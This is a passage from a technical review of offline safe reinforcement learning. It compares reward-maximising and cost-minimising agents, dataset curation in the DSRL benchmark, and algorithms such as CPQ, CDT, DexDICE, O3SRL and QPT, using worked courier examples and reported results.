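*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. It shows that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

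Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 therefore reverses the agent's behaviour, because the value of death stays at zero while all the other values fall. Normally, though, adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice between policies unchanged.

A cost agent maximises −c, so it is on the negative side of this divide. But the theorem doesn't imply that the walker will fall, because it requires strictly negative rewards and a walker below the speed limit has zero cost. It doesn't cover MetaDrive's crashes either, because they have their own cost.

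IQL's first author had studied the same effect in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examine methods in which a second network, the discriminator, produces a score D between 0 and 1 for how much an action resembles the expert's. The agent's reward is a function of D, and the choice of function matters even if D contains no information:

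- log D is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode early
- −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging it.

To test the positive version, they fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, which gives a constant reward of about 0.69 per step. An agent trained only on this constant reward, without demonstrations, reached a true reward of around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's. The SAC+BC cost agent on HopperVelocity, which received no reward for staying upright, reached a true reward of 29. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

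The positive version failed on two robot-arm tasks in which the arm had to finish quickly. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent didn't learn to imitate the expert, because it would have stopped receiving reward once it finished the task.

### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy is to charge the agent for unfinished time. If an episode that could last H steps ends after T, training adds a cost of u for each missing step:

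training cost = c_1 + … + c_T + u(H − T)

This is equivalent to giving the agent a bonus of u for every step it completes, since the two totals differ only by the constant uH. With u at 0.01, the easy-mean agent that stopped after 18 steps would have a training cost of 1 + 9.82 = 10.82, while a parked car would still have a training cost of zero.

The penalty therefore makes parking better than crashing, but it doesn't reward driving. On Walker2dVelocity, it would favour staying upright, but standing still would be as good as walking.

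The right value of u depends on the task, because it has to exceed the average cost per step of the best way to continue. Otherwise, ending early will still give a lower total cost. If u is too high, the agent will accept real cost to prolong the episode. With u at 1, for example, a hopper would lower its total cost by speeding for ten steps if this delayed its fall by eleven. The designer also has to decide which endings should incur this cost. MetaDrive ends an episode when the car reaches its destination, so adding u for each remaining step would penalize the agent for succeeding.

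Another option is to let the episode continue after a failure. Collisions end the episode in MetaDrive, but in MetaUrban, a related simulator, the agent instead gets a negative reward at each step of a collision, according to its documentation. This option assumes that the simulation still makes sense after a crash. It also requires new data, because existing recordings stop where the old rules ended the episode. It wouldn't help at all on the velocity tasks, because a robot that lies on the ground for 1,000 steps doesn't exceed the speed limit.

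The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn the value of ending instead of fixing it at zero. After the last step, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and which has its own reward r_a at every step. The return from the final step becomes

R_T = r_T + γr_a / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.99, the second term is 99 times r_a. The discriminator learns r_a by comparing how often the expert and the agent reach the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues found this formula much less stable in training than adding the absorbing state to the data and letting the Q-function learn its value step by step.

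*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that this turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code to add the terminal states. The approach also assumes that expert demonstrations show which endings are desirable, and a cost agent has no such expert. Its designer could add absorbing states to the recordings without collecting new data, but would still have to choose the cost of those states by hand, which raises the same questions as choosing u.

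## How much of the split comes from the training data?

An agent that only imitates can end up at either extreme, depending on which data it copies. Suppose the courier's data cover 20 days of shortcuts, 10 of long routes and 10 of waiting at the depot. A clone of all 40 days takes the shortcut for half its deliveries and splits the rest evenly between the long route and waiting. It gets a reward of 65 at a cost of 27.5, which is reckless because the cost limit is 20. A clone of only the 20 days within the limit splits its deliveries evenly between the long route and waiting, and gets a reward of 30 at a cost of 5. It is overly conservative, because the best policy within the limit earns 70.

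Neither clone was trained to raise reward or lower cost. If the data had contained 5 days of shortcuts instead of 20, the clone trained on all of it would have earned a reward of 44 at a cost of 14, which is safe.

### Where the DSRL recordings came from

For most tasks, Liu and colleagues made the recordings with expert policies that learned online under a cost limit. They trained the experts with a library of seven constrained algorithms, gradually raising or lowering the limit so that the experts would reach many different balances of reward and cost. They also kept the experts' actions fairly random to encourage exploration. They then pooled the trajectories for each task, plotted them by total cost and total reward, and removed some from the crowded regions.

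The MetaDrive recordings came from a standard driver model instead. Liu and colleagues varied how aggressively it drove.

Thinning gives a learner more varied examples, but it also changes the dataset's average reward and cost. By the occupation-measure argument above, a perfect clone would roughly match both averages. A different thinning rule could therefore make a clone of the whole dataset safer or less safe, even if the task stayed the same.

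Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) found in *DexDICE* that more than half of the trajectories in the resulting data exceeded the cost limit on 24 of the 38 tasks, even though the limit for each task was the middle or loosest of the three standard ones. The table gives five examples, in which "high-reward" means a higher reward than 90 per cent of the safe trajectories for the same task.

| Task | Cost limit | Safe share of all trajectories | Safe share of high-reward trajectories |
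|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 40 | 19% | 3% |
| BallCircle | 40 | 43% | 12% |
| CarGoal1 | 40 | 54% | 47% |
| CarRun | 20 | 72% | 52% |
| MetaDrive medium-mean | 20 | 87% | 52% |

On PointCircle1, a learner that favours high-reward recordings will almost always copy unsafe ones. On CarRun, about half of the high-reward recordings are safe, which fits the narrow gap between the two IQL agents there.

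### Cloning everything, or only the safe recordings

Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of behaviour-cloning policy on every task. BC-All imitates all the trajectories. BC-Safe imitates only those within the cost limit, so each limit requires training a separate policy. Both use the same imitation loss, which contains neither reward nor cost. Each entry below gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

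| Family | BC-All | BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.46 at 3.03 | 0.34 at 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.64 at 3.36 | 0.52 at 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 at 2.06 | 0.18 at 0.58 |

BC-All was safe on 7 of the 38 tasks, and BC-Safe was safe on 31. More than half of BC-Safe's average cost in MetaDrive came from the hard-sparse task, where its cost was 3.25. Without that task, the average would be 0.24.

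Over all 38 tasks, BC-All averaged a reward of 0.49 and BC-Safe 0.34. That difference of 0.15 is a little under half of the 0.32 gap between the IQL reward agent and cost agent. Choosing the recordings is therefore enough to produce a large gap. This does not mean that the data cause half of the split, because BC-Safe copies anything within the cost limit and does not minimize cost.

On CarGoal1, the training data is enough to produce nearly the whole gap. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, repeated the comparison on 15 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 25 for the navigation tasks and 20 for the velocity tasks. Their clone of all the CarGoal1 data had a raw reward of 15.6 at a cost of 22.4, and their clone of the safe trajectories had 10.1 at 9.0. The IQL reward agent had 13.7 at 26.1, which is worse on both measures than the clone of all the data, and the IQL cost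 agent had 11.8 at 9.4. The figures vary between implementations. For example, Liu and colleagues' BC-All had the same reward on this task at about half the cost.

How much reward is lost by filtering for safe trajectories depends on what those trajectories contain. On AntVelocity, Liu and colleagues' clones had a reward of 0.98 with and without the filter, which cut normalised cost from 3.72 to 0.29. On PointCircle1, the filter cut reward from 0.79 to 0.41. Some of that loss was avoidable, since CDT, which learns from both reward and cost, was also safe there and had a reward of 0.59. BC-Safe copies the average safe trajectory, and the thinning step ensures that many safe trajectories earn little reward.

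In the navigation tasks, a policy cloned from a recording that was safe only because of an easy layout doesn't learn caution. But the low-cost recordings must also contain different driving, because Haroon and Fleming's safe filter cut the clone's cost from 77 to 21 on PointGoal2.

#### Other ways of choosing recordings

Haroon and Fleming also cloned sets of trajectories that were the same size as the safe set but chosen by other rules. The clone of the safe trajectories met the cost limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, compared with one task for a clone of randomly chosen trajectories and none for a clone of the highest-reward trajectories.

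Choosing the lowest-reward trajectories worked on eight tasks but failed badly on four of the five velocity tasks, even though those trajectories had low costs. Low reward is therefore a poor substitute for a cost label.

They also tried a finer filter, cloning safe short segments instead of whole safe trajectories, but that clone was safe on only two tasks. Their explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, and a learner that treats the steps separately loses that coordination.

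#### When a clone does worse than its data

A perfect clone of safe trajectories would be safe, because if every trajectory's cost is within the limit, the average is too. BC-Safe nevertheless exceeded the limit on 7 of 38 tasks in one study and 3 of 15 in the other. Real clones make small errors that take them to states missing from the training data, where they are more likely to make further errors. Training only on trajectories just under the limit also leaves little room for error.

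HalfCheetahVelocity is an extreme example. The highest-cost trajectory in the DSRL data spent about 250 steps above the speed limit. Liu and colleagues' BC-All has a normalised cost of 13.1 on this task, or about 450 steps above the limit, while Haroon and Fleming's version spent 106 steps above it. Imitation evidently does not keep an agent's cost within the range of its data, and that cost can vary a lot between training runs.

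### Removing good or bad examples

The cloning results compare training on whole datasets with training on only their safe part. Liu and colleagues also removed the data in particular regions of the cost-reward plot and retrained their benchmark algorithms, most of which learn from both reward and cost. The tasks and scoring stayed the same, so any systematic change in the policies came from the data.

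One filter discards trajectories in the top half of the reward range if their cost is below half the maximum. The remaining trajectories mostly have either low reward and low cost or high reward and high cost. Liu and colleagues call such a dataset tempting, after "tempting policies", which earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, algorithms trained on this kind of dataset usually had high reward and high cost.

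The opposite filter discards high-cost data in the top half of the reward range. Policies trained on the remaining data tended to incur less cost. Liu and colleagues warn that these policies may also earn less reward, because the dataset contains fewer high-reward examples.

These results show the direction of the effect but not its size, since Liu and colleagues present them only as averages in a chart. They also did not train separate reward agents and cost agents on the filtered data. The tempting dataset should be especially harmful to a reward agent, because it leaves out the recordings from which the agent could have learned to earn high reward at low cost.

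Two other filters changed the amount and reliability of the data. Most algorithms incurred less cost when they had more trajectories to learn from. Relabelling up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward made several algorithms much worse. CPQ, for instance, earned less reward and incurred more cost in Safety-Gymnasium.

### Learning from a fast demonstrator and a safe one

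If high-reward safe trajectories are scarce, a learner might be able to combine fast but unsafe demonstrations with slow but safe ones. Seo and colleagues propose DexDICE, which does this without reward or cost labels. It uses a few "performant" demonstrations, a few "safe" ones and a larger set of unlabelled trajectories that show how the environment behaves.

Let d be the learner's occupation measure (how often it takes each action in each state), and let d_P and d_S be those of the performant and safe demonstrators. An obvious approach is to stay close to both:

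minimise D(d ‖ d_P) + αD(d ‖ d_S)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and α sets the weight on the safe demonstrator. DexDICE instead solves

minimise D(d ‖ d_P) subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0

The learner may only do things that the safe demonstrator sometimes did, but it may do them as often as it likes.

The courier example shows the difference. Suppose the performant courier takes the shortcut for 60 per cent of deliveries, takes the long route for 30 per cent and waits for 10 per cent. The safe courier waits for 80 per cent and takes the long route for 20 per cent.

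| Policy | Long route | Wait | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the safe courier | 20% | 80% | 12 | 2 |
| Close to both couriers (α = 1) | 46% | 54% | 28 | 4.6 |
| Within the safe courier's options | 75% | 25% | 45 | 7.5 |

None of the three policies takes the shortcut, because the safe courier never did. The policy that stays close to both couriers still waits on more than half of its deliveries, since its objective penalises any departure from the safe courier's habits, including waiting. A larger α would make it wait even more. The last policy drops the shortcut but otherwise keeps the performant courier's 3-to-1 preference for the long route over waiting.

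Seo and colleagues confirmed this in a small grid world, where they could solve both problems exactly. As the safe demonstrator became less efficient, the policy that matched the demonstrator's distribution earned less reward, but the policy that stayed within the demonstrator's range of actions kept a high reward at low cost.

#### What the range of actions leaves out

The constraint doesn't depend on how often the learner takes an action, which matters if the action is acceptable only in moderation. A courier who takes one shortcut and nine long routes has a daily cost of 14 and is safe at a limit of 20. If this courier provides the safe demonstrations, the constraint permits the shortcut. Under DexDICE's exact solution, the learner would then take the shortcut for two thirds of deliveries, at a daily cost of about 37.

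Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their policy avoids the unsafe region with high probability, but they assume that every demonstrated state and action is individually safe. They label a DSRL trajectory safe if its total cost is below the limit, so a trajectory labelled safe can include steps that incur cost. The policy they train in practice also gives every action some probability, so it can't stay strictly within the range.

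The two demonstrators' behaviour must also overlap. If the safe courier only waits, waiting is all the learner may do. On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, DexDICE struggled when it had only two safe demonstrations, and also when no more than 5 per cent of the performant demonstrations were safe.

#### Benchmark and robot results

On the DSRL tasks, Seo and colleagues gave each method ten performant trajectories, ten safe ones and the full dataset without labels. DexDICE was safe on 31 of the 38 tasks and had the highest reward of any safe method on 19. A policy cloned from the performant trajectories was safe on only five.

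The most informative comparison is with DemoDICE-S, which stays close to both demonstrators. It was safe on 32 tasks, one more than DexDICE, but was the best safe method on only nine. Its reward was also lower than DexDICE's in every family: 0.27 against 0.37 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.46 against 0.59 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 0.33 against 0.50 in MetaDrive. DexDICE's advantage is therefore in reward, as the courier example suggests, while its safety record is about the same.

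Seo and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that had to drive to a goal past two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, including 10 fast, aggressive ones and 10 slow, careful ones. A policy trained to imitate the careful runs reached the goal without a collision in eight of its ten trials, and those eight took 36.0 seconds on average. DexDICE succeeded in all ten of its trials and took 16.9 seconds on average.

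The clone of the careful runs was also less safe than DexDICE. It spent 3.8 per cent of its time steps too close to an obstacle, while DexDICE spent none. The clone copied the operator's slow pace, which only happened to accompany safety in these demonstrations, but did not reliably copy the operator's clearance from obstacles.

With ten trials per method, the difference between eight successes and ten could easily be chance, but the difference in time is large and consistent. The results give less support to the argument against matching distributions. DemoDICE-U, another method that stays close to both demonstrators, took only 15.9 seconds and spent 0.7 per cent of its steps too close to an obstacle, although it failed twice.

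### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

DexDICE deliberately restricts the learner to safe data. Many ordinary offline algorithms have a similar restriction built in, and it can matter more than the reward signal. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary offline agents on standard datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward.

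One dataset came from a mediocre policy for the one-legged hopper. That policy stayed upright for an average of 457 steps out of 1,000, and a policy trained to imitate it lasted 541. ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, lasted 808 steps when trained on the true reward and 998 when trained on the negated reward.

The first cause is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of anything the data cover poorly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that online algorithms often do the opposite and favour the unfamiliar to learn about it. Pessimism encourages an offline agent to stay near the recorded data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts a penalty that grows with uncertainty, and notes that the agent will then avoid poorly covered regions even if they are good.

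Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody gave it a constraint:

maximise the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the data

The hidden cost is 1 for any state and action that the data don't cover and 0 otherwise. The cost applies to the whole episode, so the agent must also avoid familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states later, whereas imitation doesn't account for those later states.

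The second cause is a bias in the data's coverage. A hopper's recording stops when it falls, so only hoppers that stay upright have long recordings, and an agent has to stay upright to stay within the data. Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each fall before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling.

Where this bias was missing, the effect largely disappeared. The HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than a clone. The effect was also weaker on datasets from many different policies, because an agent can stay within such data in many ways, some of them bad.

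A cost agent is like the agents in these experiments, since −c is the wrong reward for reaching a goal. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it can still reach the goal if nearly all the trajectories in the data do. But DSRL includes a wide range of behaviour by design, so a cost agent trained on it is less likely to do so.

### A reward agent trained on mostly safe data

The same theory implies that a reward agent need not be reckless. Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe states, whatever reward it maximises. The agent needs no cost signal because whoever selected the data already excluded unsafe states.

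The theorem requires entirely safe data, and the result can be very different if the data are only mostly safe. Suppose that a pessimistic courier has 10,000 recorded deliveries, nearly all by the long route, and subtracts 20/√n from the estimated reward of an option recorded n times. The adjusted estimate for the long route is about 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. If 100 of the deliveries used the shortcut, its adjusted estimate is 10 − 2 = 8, so the reward agent always takes it, even though 99 per cent of the deliveries avoided it. If only four deliveries used the shortcut, its adjusted estimate is 10 − 10 = 0, and the agent takes the long route.

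The small number of costly examples protects this agent. Even a small share of a large dataset can be enough to learn from, so the protection disappears as the dataset grows if the share of costly examples stays the same.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on the 16 navigation and circle tasks in DSRL's Safety-Gymnasium family. They deleted every step that incurred cost, then trained ATAC to maximise reward on the rest. By DSRL's averaged score, the agent was safe on nine tasks. On CarGoal1, its reward was 0.50 and its normalised cost was 0.99, but on the four circle tasks its normalised cost was between 2.8 and 6.0.

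On the same 16 tasks, BC-Safe was safe on 13, but its average reward was 0.23, compared with 0.31 for ATAC. So the reward agent still tended towards higher reward and higher cost with every costly example removed from its training data, although less than its training objective alone would suggest. Deleting single steps may also be the wrong way to filter the data, because the steps that take a robot to the edge of the safe zone incur no cost and so remain. The agent can learn to avoid them only by inferring that they lead to states the data no longer cover.

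The protection also depends on the algorithm. IQL, which Chemingui and colleagues used for their more successful pair of agents, is less reliably pessimistic than ATAC. On the mediocre hopper data with the wrong rewards, IQL agents lasted 539 to 631 steps, at best slightly longer than the clone.

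## Do algorithms trained on both signals avoid the two extremes?

Training on both reward and cost doesn't reliably keep an algorithm away from the extremes. Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) reached both in Liu and colleagues' results on the DSRL benchmark. On CarButton2, where a car presses buttons among hazards, it had a normalised reward of 0.37 and a normalised cost of 12.5. For a policy that behaved the same way at all three cost limits, that normalised cost would equal a raw cost of about 430 per episode. On the nine MetaDrive driving tasks, CPQ averaged a normalised reward of −0.06 and a normalised cost of 0.06.

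### Three designs

#### An adaptive price: BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost penalty to offline algorithms that otherwise only maximise reward. The policy maximises Qʳ − λQᶜ, and λ, the price of cost, changes during training. In its simplest form, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ))

where Ĉ is the policy's estimated cost and η is a step size. The price rises while the estimated cost is above the limit κ and falls while it is below. DSRL's versions use a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, which also reacts to the size of the current excess and to how fast it is changing.

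The underlying algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions. BCQ generates actions that resemble the recorded ones and adjusts them slightly, while BEAR penalises a statistical distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.

Xu and colleagues, who designed CPQ, argue that staying close to the data can be incompatible with the cost limit. The 40 recorded courier days in the previous section had an average cost of 27.5, so a policy that has to match them closely can't meet a limit of 20.

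#### Blocking actions: CPQ

CPQ therefore has no explicit penalty for departing from the data. Instead, it treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe and blocks every action whose estimated cost is above the limit:

- It trains Qᶜ to give out-of-distribution actions a high cost, aiming for 1.5 times the limit. A separate network, trained on the recorded actions, detects which of the policy's actions are unusual.
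- It trains Qʳ towards r + γ × 1(Qᶜ(s′, a′) ≤ κ) × Qʳ(s′, a′), so future reward counts only if the next action is within the limit.
- It trains the policy to maximise 1(Qᶜ(s, a) ≤ κ) × Qʳ(s, a), so a blocked action has a value of 0.

Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, which makes 0 the lowest possible value. But in many DSRL tasks, rewards can be negative, for example when a car moves away from its goal. If the permitted actions in some state have a Qʳ of −2, a blocked action with a value of 0 ranks higher, so the rule favours the actions it should prevent. If CPQ blocks every action that the policy tries, they all have a value of 0, and the policy can't learn from these values which action is least bad. Both problems follow from the formulas, but DSRL's scores don't measure how often they occur.

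#### Requesting a reward and a cost: CDT

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) uses a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, instead of Q-functions. The transformer predicts the recorded action from the last few steps of a trajectory. At each step, it also receives the total reward and total cost still to come in that recording.

After training, the user replaces these totals with a target reward and a target cost. As the agent receives rewards and costs, the program subtracts them from the targets. If the target cost is 20 and the agent has incurred 3, the target for the rest of the episode is 17.

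Some requests are impossible, such as a courier's day with a reward of 100 at a cost of 20. CDT handles these by adding relabelled copies of good recordings to its training data (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the best recorded day within the limit had a reward of 68 at a cost of 18. CDT adds a copy of that day labelled with a reward of 100 and a cost of 20, so the network learns to respond to the impossible request with the best behaviour that the limit allows.

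CDT is still a form of imitation, so recordings that were safe only because of an easy layout can mislead it. Liu and colleagues found that CDT struggled most in Safety-Gymnasium, where the tasks are more random.

### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues also tested COptiDICE, which weights the recorded actions so that the weighted data resemble the behaviour of a good policy within the cost limit. The table counts results over DSRL's 38 tasks, using scores averaged over the three limits.

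| Algorithm | Safe tasks | Safe, but with a reward of 0.10 or less | Normalised cost above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| CPQ | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 9 | 19 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0 | 19 |

CPQ was safe on almost as many tasks as CDT, but it usually gave up nearly all the reward to do so. It was safe and earned a reward above 0.10 on only six tasks. BEAR-Lag's results varied by task family. It averaged a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 0.39 in MetaDrive, but a reward of 0.48 and a cost of 3.80 in Bullet-Safety-Gym.

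BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE failed mainly by exceeding the cost limit. In MetaDrive, COptiDICE averaged a reward of 0.58 at a cost of 2.77 and was unsafe on all nine tasks.

CDT was the most balanced of the five. It exceeded the cost limit on 17 tasks, but usually not by much. BC-Safe, which only imitates safe recordings, was safe on ten more tasks than CDT but earned less reward in every task family.

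Episode length may also matter. The circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym are almost identical, but CPQ's normalised cost was 0.33 on Bullet-Safety-Gym's CarCircle and 2.29 and 2.69 on the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bullet-Safety-Gym's shorter episodes make training easier.

### What happens when the cost estimate is wrong

Liu and colleagues attribute the swings between recklessness and excessive caution to errors in estimating future cost (Qᶜ), which matter more when an algorithm compares its estimates with a limit.

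Take a courier who makes eight deliveries by the long route and two by the shortcut, for a reward of 68 at a true cost of 18. The limit is 20, so this plan is safe. Now suppose that an algorithm with an adaptive price estimates the cost incorrectly:

- **Estimated cost of 10.** The courier appears to have 10 to spare, so the price falls and the courier takes more shortcuts. If the estimate is always 8 too low, training settles at a true cost of 28, with a reward of 78. The courier is 40 per cent over the limit.
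- **Estimated cost of 30.** The courier appears to be 10 over the limit, so the price rises. If the estimate is always 12 too high, training settles at a true cost of 8, with a reward of 48. The limit would have allowed a reward of 70.

CPQ has no adjustable penalty weight on cost, so an error in a cost estimate directly affects whether an action is allowed. Underestimating cost by 8 is harmless for an action with a true cost of 18, which is within the limit, but the same error wrongly admits an action with a true cost of 28 by estimating it at 20. Estimating the cost of 18 as 30 blocks a useful action.

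CPQ deliberately raises cost estimates for out-of-distribution actions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the increase can spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data. They therefore don't use Qᶜ as a penalty with an adaptive weight, a combination that worked badly in their early experiments.

DSRL's scores can't confirm that estimation error is the cause, because in MetaDrive CPQ may have learned to end episodes early instead of overestimating the cost of driving. A later test also suggests early endings. With a cost limit of 5, CPQ averaged a normalised cost of 0.24, or a raw cost of 1.2, which is close to one crash per episode.

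### Why an adaptive price can oscillate

An adaptive penalty weight may never settle if behaviour changes abruptly, as the courier's does. It can also oscillate when cost responds smoothly but after a delay.

Suppose a policy fully trained with multiplier λ has a cost of 40 − 10λ. With a cost limit of 20, the right value of λ is 2. Training starts at λ = 0, and each round adds 0.1 × (cost − 20) to λ. If the policy adjusts immediately to each new λ, then λ goes from 0 to 2 in one round and stays there.

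If the policy responds one round late, its cost in successive rounds is

40, 40, 20, 0, 0, 20, 40, 40, …

and the cycle never ends. The price continues to rise in the second round because the policy hasn't yet responded to the first increase. By the time cost reaches 20, the price is already 4, which is twice what it should be. Someone who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a policy at twice the limit or one with no cost at all.

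Halving the step size makes these swings die out, and a PID controller can also dampen them. Delays in real training are longer and less predictable, however, because the policy takes many updates to adjust to a new penalty weight, and the Q-functions take many more to adjust to the changed policy.

Offline learning adds another difficulty because the algorithm has to adjust the weight on cost using an estimate of its policy's cost, which an online algorithm can measure. The weight may therefore settle even though the policy's actual cost misses the limit. Hu and colleagues add that changing the limit after training disrupts the weight again, so these methods need retraining for each new limit.

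### When the two gradients conflict

Each training step changes the policy's parameters along a *gradient*, the direction that improves an objective fastest. Reward and cost each have their own gradient, and a step that improves one may worsen the other. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, DRCORL, that measures this conflict and corrects for it.

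Let g_r be the gradient for reward and g_c the gradient for an objective that subtracts λ times the cost above the limit from the reward. DRCORL computes the angle φ between them:

cos φ = (g_r · g_c) / (|g_r| × |g_c|)

If the angle is below 90°, it averages the gradients. If the angle is larger, it first removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / |g_c|²) × g_c

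g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_r · g_c / |g_r|²) × g_r

Suppose a policy has two parameters and the gradients are g_r = (3, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), which are 135° apart. Their average is (1, 0.5), which points slightly against g_c, so a small step along it would make the penalised objective worse. The correction changes the gradients to g_r⁺ = (1.5, 1.5) and g_c⁺ = (0, 1). A small step along their average, (0.75, 1.25), improves both objectives.

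Correcting the gradients works only while some direction improves both reward and cost. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both corrected gradients are zero and the policy stops changing, whether or not it is within the cost limit. DRCORL therefore also sets a margin on each side of the limit and uses these margins to switch between improving reward, combining the gradients and reducing cost. This switching again depends on an estimate of cost.

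DRCORL also penalises departures from a model of the recorded behaviour, and Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost of a policy that stays close to it. The bound is the cost of the recorded behaviour plus a term that contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. With a divergence of 0.01 from the recorded behaviour, a maximum cost of 1 per step and no other error, that term is about 1,400. The highest possible discounted cost is only 100, so in practice the bound guarantees very little. It also doesn't ensure safety when the recorded behaviour is unsafe, as it often is in DSRL.

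### Newer methods under tight limits

The older algorithms do much worse when the limits are tighter than DSRL's. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduces FOCAL, compares algorithms on 26 tasks with a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families. BCQ-Lag was safe on one task, COptiDICE on two and CDT on ten. CPQ was safe on 12, but its reward was zero or negative on all of them.

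Three newer methods did much better. The table gives their average scores, but these can't be used to rank the methods because the rows cover different tasks and limits.

| Method | Tasks | Limit | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym | 5 | 0.51 | 0.16 | None |
| O3SRL | 7 Safety-Gymnasium | 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | PointCircle1 (1.31) |
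| QPT | 21 Safety-Gymnasium | 10 | 0.42 | 0.69 | None |
| QPT | 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym | 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | None |
| QPT | 9 MetaDrive | 10 | 0.71 | 0.84 | None |
| FOCAL | 9 Safety-Gymnasium | 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 | None |
| FOCAL | 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym | 5 | 0.54 | 0.17 | None |
| FOCAL | 9 MetaDrive | 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | None |

#### O3SRL: choosing among fixed prices

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the gradually changing price with a choice among five fixed prices between 0 and 5. Every ten updates, a bandit algorithm picks one of them. (Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly from a set of options and make the more successful ones more likely.) High prices become more likely when the policy's cost exceeds the limit, and low prices when it has cost to spare. Meanwhile, TD3+BC continues to train the policy on the reward

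r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

This avoids a separate estimate of the policy's cost in every round. Errors in those estimates could build up. The formula also gives the agent a small bonus, λ(1 − γ)κ, for each step it completes, which should discourage it from ending episodes early.

Chemingui and colleagues also trained policies on DroneCircle with a fixed penalty on cost. At a limit of 40, the five penalties they tried produced raw costs of about 91, 88, 75, 3 and 0, from the smallest penalty to the largest. The first three policies exceeded the limit, and the other two stayed far below it. O3SRL reached a cost of 34 with a reward of 0.65. Choosing at random between the policies with costs of 75 and 3, with suitable probabilities, would give the same average reward and cost.

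The designer still has to choose the maximum penalty weight on cost, and a bad choice can produce either extreme. With a cost limit of 5 and a maximum weight of 2, O3SRL was unsafe on five of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and its cost on DroneCircle was 13 times the limit. With a maximum weight of 10, it incurred no cost on DroneCircle, but its reward was 0.37, compared with 0.49 at the standard maximum of 5.

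O3SRL can also stay far below a looser cost limit. On BallRun, its reward was 0.26 at a raw cost of 1.2 when the limit was 20, and 0.53 at a raw cost of 28.4 when the limit was 40. Using the policy trained for the limit of 40 in 69 per cent of episodes and the other policy in the rest would give an average reward of about 0.45 at an average cost of 20, so the policy trained for the limit of 20 is overly conservative.

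The theory behind O3SRL guarantees a good result only for the average of all the policies produced during training, but the experiments keep only the last one. That policy was usually safe, though not in every run. On DroneRun, the three training runs had a mean normalised cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since cost can't be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit.

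#### QPT: a transformer guided by Q-functions

Hu and colleagues' method, QPT, adds two terms to the training objective of a transformer like CDT's. One rewards actions with a high Qʳ, and the other penalises actions with a high Qᶜ. When the agent acts, QPT uses the transformer to generate 50 candidate actions, varying the target reward while keeping the target cost the same. It then picks the action with the highest Qʳ among those whose Qᶜ is within the remaining cost budget.

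An ablation on HopperVelocity shows how each term pulls the policy in its own direction. All the scores are for a limit of 10.

| Training | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Q-function | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Reward Q-function only | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Cost Q-function only | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.51 |
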